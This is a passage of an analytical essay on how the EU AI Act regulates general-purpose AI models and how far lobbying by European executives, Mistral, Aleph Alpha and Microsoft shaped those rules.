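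The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines general-purpose AI models much as Parliament had defined foundation models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation, including on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the law themselves;
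- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models do not have to meet the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

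A model falls into this heavier class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training data. By this estimate, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is below the threshold, and about 3.6 × 10^25 for one with 400 billion, which is above it. The European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

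Computing power is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can make a smaller model more capable. The law therefore lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and requires it to update the threshold when necessary. This also settled the autumn's dispute over the criteria by putting the number in the law, as Parliament wanted, while letting the Commission change it.

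Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure adequate cybersecurity, and evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. All the duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025.

Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a provider can follow an approved code of practice to show that it meets these duties. It can also show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. A company that doesn't follow a code must still obey the law, whereas the non-paper would largely have replaced the law with codes.

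The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the models. Parliament had wanted an independent body that mainly advised and coordinated. The Commission has the power to enforce these rules, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026). The maximum is higher than in Parliament's text, although most models have fewer duties.

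### The letter's demands and the outcome

The June signatories and the three governments agreed that the law should regulate AI according to the risk of each use and contain few detailed rules for models. They disagreed about enforcement. In the English version of their letter, the signatories wrote that basic safety duties "must be enforced", and they wanted an EU regulator. The governments would have left safety to codes of conduct without sanctions, and they raised a governance body only as a possibility.

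The letter went further than the final law on safety tests. The signatories wanted new models tested before they were introduced, and did not limit this to the largest models. Under the final law, a developer whose model is below the systemic-risk level must document the tests it has run, but the rules for general-purpose AI models do not require it to run any particular tests.

| Demand in the letter | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final law |
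|---|---|---|---|
| A risk-based approach that takes account of use | Seven duties for all foundation models and three more for generative ones, regardless of use | Rules for applications; only model cards for the models themselves | Duties for all general-purpose AI models regardless of use; more for those with systemic risk |
| Broad principles instead of detailed rules | Duties in the law, many in broad terms | Codes of conduct | Duties in the law; codes of practice and standards supply details |
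| An EU regulatory body of experts | AI Office to advise and coordinate; national authorities to impose fines | A governance body that "could" check model cards | AI Office within the Commission; a scientific panel can alert it to risky models |
| Rules that adapt to the technology | Technical standards and the state of the art | Codes and standards | The same, plus a threshold that the Commission can change |
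| Dialogue with business | Advisory forum and regular talks with developers | Model cards based on developers' best practices | Developers can help draft codes of practice |
| Enforced duty of care in development | Risk reduction, data controls and quality management for all | Codes without sanctions at first | Duty to assess and reduce risks only for models with systemic risk |
| Enforced labels for AI content | Yes, for generative models | Not mentioned | Yes, in a separate article on AI systems |
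| Enforced safety tests before release | For all foundation models | Test results as possible content of model cards | Adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk |
| No disproportionate costs or liability risks | Same duties for companies of every size; fines up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | No fines at first | Fewer duties for most models and a partial open-source exemption; fines up to €15 million or 3% |
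| A binding framework with the United States | General language about international cooperation | G7 principles as a model for codes | None |

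## How much the letter changed the outcome

Lobby watchdogs and French senators have blamed Cédric O and Mistral for the lighter rules on foundation models. Since O also helped to launch the June letter, it is tempting to conclude that the letter worked. But this can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- The final law resembled what the signatories wanted. Comparing the letter with the law is enough to test this.
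- The signatories or their arguments reached the people who decided. This needs records of meetings, internal papers, or a government position that repeats an argument only the signatories had made.
- The law would have been different without the letter. This needs a decision-maker who changed position because of it, or at least a shift soon after 30 June 2023 that has no better explanation.

Ministers also meet companies they already agree with, so access to ministers does not prove that the lobbying changed the law, although critics of the lobbying often treat it as proof.

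### Who was satisfied with the law

The final law partly met the letter's demands. It gave most developers lighter duties than Article 28b would have, but those duties apply regardless of how a model is used.

The two best-known European developers were content with the final Act. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called it "fine" (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). The German AI Association, whose leaders had signed the letter, still disliked the law's definition of AI. But when Germany's approval was in doubt in January 2024, the association suggested that the Act's failure might do more damage than its adoption, because companies could face months of uncertainty (KI Bundesverband, 2024).

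O, one of the letter's initiators, was less satisfied and thinks he lost on its main complaint. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He praised parts of the Act but said it made no sense to regulate models above a certain level of training power regardless of how people use them. He said Mistral could manage this but small AI companies could not. His argument about small companies is weak for now, since few of them can afford to train a model at the threshold. It would become stronger if training got much cheaper and the Commission left the threshold where it is.

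The part of the law that O dislikes most is close to something Microsoft had requested. In a position paper of 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked the negotiators to focus only on the most capable foundation models. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025) reports that the company also wanted a computing-power threshold to identify them. The letter contains neither idea, so this part of the law resembles Microsoft's requests more than the signatories', though resemblance does not prove influence. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted either. It opposed the summary of copyrighted training data, but a summary of training content is now compulsory.

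### The route through Paris

O had unusually good connections. According to the PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research centre, he was treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign and then advised both the president and the prime minister on digital affairs before joining the government. He became a shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, so he was in that role when he helped to launch the letter.

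Mistral was also lobbying directly. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that the company opened an office in Brussels with O in the summer of 2023. In July its representatives met Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, and in October it had three meetings with members of the European Parliament about open-source AI.

Macron invited Mistral and Dust, another French start-up with a signatory on the list, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Stanislas Polu, a founder of Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. This is strong evidence that the founders had access to the president, but Wang dates Polu's post to 15 June 2023, two weeks before the letter appeared, so they did not need the letter to reach him. Polu's remark also does not mention the AI Act, and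 he may have been referring to public money for AI.

In September 2023, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up an advisory committee on generative AI. At least four of its members had signed the letter: O, Mensch, Yann LeCun of Meta and Luc Julia of Renault. Google also had a seat. The committee also gave the signatories regular contact with the government in the months before the non-paper, though membership alone does not show what they told ministers about the AI Act.

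Mistral's interests and French policy matched most clearly on open source. Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), and the final law partly exempts them. But the letter's demands don't include open source, so this success, if it was one, probably came from Mistral's own lobbying.

### O's conflict of interest

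As secretary of state in 2022, O told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different rules in Europe and America. Corporate Europe Observatory presents the letter as a complete reversal. O told the inquiry in 2026 that his positions had not changed at all.

O still supports strict rules for risky uses. He told the inquiry that he regretted the planned delay of the duties for high-risk AI, even though his new company, which sells educational AI products to parents, would benefit from it. His 2022 remark does not contradict his opposition to Article 28b, which nobody had proposed at the time, but it fits poorly with the letter's demand for a level playing field with the United States. He also testified that the rules he had publicly opposed only entered the Act in September 2023, but Parliament had adopted Article 28b in June, and he had campaigned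 against it that same month.

Whether O should have been lobbying at all is a separate question. France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) reviews the private jobs that former ministers take. It ruled on his plans in *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), shortly after he left government and almost a year before Mistral was founded. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the ruling barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. He nevertheless acquired his Mistral shares through his consulting company, Nopeunteo, and Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that they earned him 23 million euros.

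In the Senate in December 2023, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the Act. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, replied that preventing conflicts of interest was the HATVP's job. He said the government had "listened to all stakeholders" and followed only the general interest, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023).

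Barrot's reply does not settle whether Mistral persuaded the government. Ministers may have sincerely believed that a French AI champion was in the general interest and still have got that belief, or the details of their policy, from Mistral. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reports a more basic objection from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. He argued that former officeholders should stay out of political work related to their old portfolio, an objection that holds even if O changed nothing.

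The HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on Cédric O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file is not a finding that he broke the rules. At a later hearing in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy described the case without naming him and said the authority's decisions might have seemed too permissive.

### Berlin and Rome

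The German case is the best test of whether a company needed the letter. Nobody from Aleph Alpha had signed it, yet between June and November 2023 the company had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. In August its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg, where he met the entire government.

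LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate only applications, not models. The German government later adopted the same position. This does not prove that Aleph Alpha caused the change, but the company already had access to the government and could make its argument without the letter. The signatures of German executives such as Siemens' Roland Busch may also have helped by showing ministers that support went beyond one start-up.

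German ministers also had reasons of their own. In April 2023, before Parliament's committees had voted on Article 28b, an internal memo in Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because the subject was getting broad media coverage. According to Meyer, the government enthusiastically championed Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch.

The desire for a national champion was at least as old in France. In the summer of 2022, the entrepreneur Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve proposed a state-backed AI non-profit to the billionaire Xavier Niel because he feared that Europe would fall behind, as Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) recounts. The non-profit was never created, but Samuelian-Werve became an adviser to Mistral and one of its major shareholders, alongside O.

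Italy's position is the hardest to attribute to the letter. No Italian company had signed it, yet Italy joined the non-paper in November. Its government evidently didn't need an appeal from its own executives to take this position, although French and German ministers may have persuaded it.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law in the Council. A block requires at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and these three represent about 47 per cent. A company that convinced France and Germany already had most of the population share it needed. The governments also had to change their position less than Parliament did, because the Council had started with lighter rules.

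### American companies and Microsoft's deal with Mistral

American companies had made the signatories' main argument before the letter did. Minutes of a meeting in March 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through a freedom of information request, show that Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". OpenAI had argued the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. The three governments' non-paper of November 2023 draws almost the same contrast. The Commission's original draft was already built around uses, so nobody can trace the governments' argument to Microsoft or to the letter.

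The American companies also had far more resources than Mistral. In a November 2023 report, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. It puts the corporate share for the whole year at 78 per cent. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with proposed wording for dozens of articles, and the US government circulated suggested edits in August.

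The number of lobbying meetings is a better measure of companies' effort than of their success. Members of the European Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month, and most of that year's meetings were with industry. Parliament then dropped the idea of treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, as the companies wanted, but it adopted Article 28b against their wishes.

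In February 2024 Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest 15 million euros and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed less lobbying from large American companies towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look into the deal under competition law.

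The overlap is a good reason to distrust Mistral's appeals to European sovereignty, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral had opposed Article 28b since its first weeks and had its own obvious interest in doing so, and Microsoft's investment was only a seventh of what Mistral had already raised by June 2023.

### What the studies can establish

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl are campaign groups, and they choose and present their material as campaigners. Their documents are still the best evidence available on who met whom and what the companies wanted, but they do not show why ministers agreed. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore goes beyond this evidence when it concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales".

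Wang's undergraduate thesis at Peking University reconstructs the negotiations step by step, a method called process tracing. It compares three possible reasons why small European companies succeeded where American ones had failed: privileged access to their home governments, a different message and more credible information. Wang rules out the message because both groups argued that strict rules would harm innovation and competitiveness. Wang attributes most of the European companies' success to access, and some of it to the trust they enjoyed as local representatives of European innovation.

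The argument is sensible, but the thesis takes much of its evidence on access from the watchdogs, so it does not independently confirm their account. Wang also describes EU lawmakers as strict until June 2023 and lenient by December, but the strict text was Parliament's and the Council had never agreed to it, so there was less of a reversal to explain. Wang mentions the letter only in passing.

According to Wang, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs said in November 2023 that heavy corporate lobbying of national governments was behind the dispute over foundation models. Barrot denied that private interests had guided France. Both were parties to the dispute, so neither statement is conclusive.

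Peer-reviewed research does not settle how much the letter mattered either. Jonas Tallberg and two colleagues, whose 2024 article Wang discusses, used the public consultation on the Act to compare what companies and other groups wanted, not what they achieved. Researchers from Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon analysed 100 news stories about four events, including the AI Act trilogues. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 249 cases that fit 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies instead of the public. One of the dominant claims was that regulation stifles innovation, which is also the letter's argument. But the cases are drawn from journalists' reports and include attempts that may have failed, and the researchers say they cannot draw a causal link from attempted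 capture to citizens' loss of influence.

### The outcome without the letter

The timing also counts against a large effect. Almost four months after the letter, the negotiators were still moving towards binding rules for all foundation models, and the three governments openly broke with this approach only in November, after a long period of direct lobbying. The delay does not rule out an earlier influence, because governments sometimes hold back objections until they see a legal text.

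The letter may have helped in two ways, both plausible but undocumented. First, it may have made the opposition look broader. In the summer of 2023 Mistral had about 20 employees and no product, so a minister who defended only Mistral's interests would have been easy to attack. The letter allowed a minister to point to Renault, Carrefour and Siemens as well. Second, it may have brought together people who campaigned again in the autumn, such as the leaders of MEDEF.

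The letter probably made little difference to the final text. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had access to their governments without it, the argument about applications predated it, and the French and German governments already wanted AI champions. Without the letter, France, Germany and Italy would most likely still have opposed Article 28b.

### The letter of July 2025

European executives tried again on 3 July 2025, when more than 45 business leaders from a group called the EU AI Champions Initiative asked the Commission for a two-year "clock stop" on the AI Act, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the request came from the chief executives of 44 companies, including Mercedes-Benz and BNP Paribas.

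Mistral and Airbus were involved in both the 2023 and 2025 letters, but only the 2025 letter represented Airbus's management. The 2025 letter had fewer signatories, but they had more authority, and its central demand was specific enough that readers can check whether it was met.

The Commission publicly ruled out a pause the next day. The duties for general-purpose AI models, which had been at the centre of the 2023 dispute, took effect that August as planned, despite the executives' request for a delay.

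The executives got more of what they wanted on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for these systems as part of a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus, which Parliament approved in June 2026. But Sifted noted when the letter appeared that the EU was already considering weakening parts of the Act, so the executives may have been pushing for something that was going to happen anyway.

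In 2025, a public appeal from dozens of chief executives was not enough to delay the duties for general-purpose models. That case is an imperfect guide to 2023, because stopping a law a month before its deadline is harder than changing a draft, and because in 2023 three large governments ended up wanting much the same thing as the signatories.
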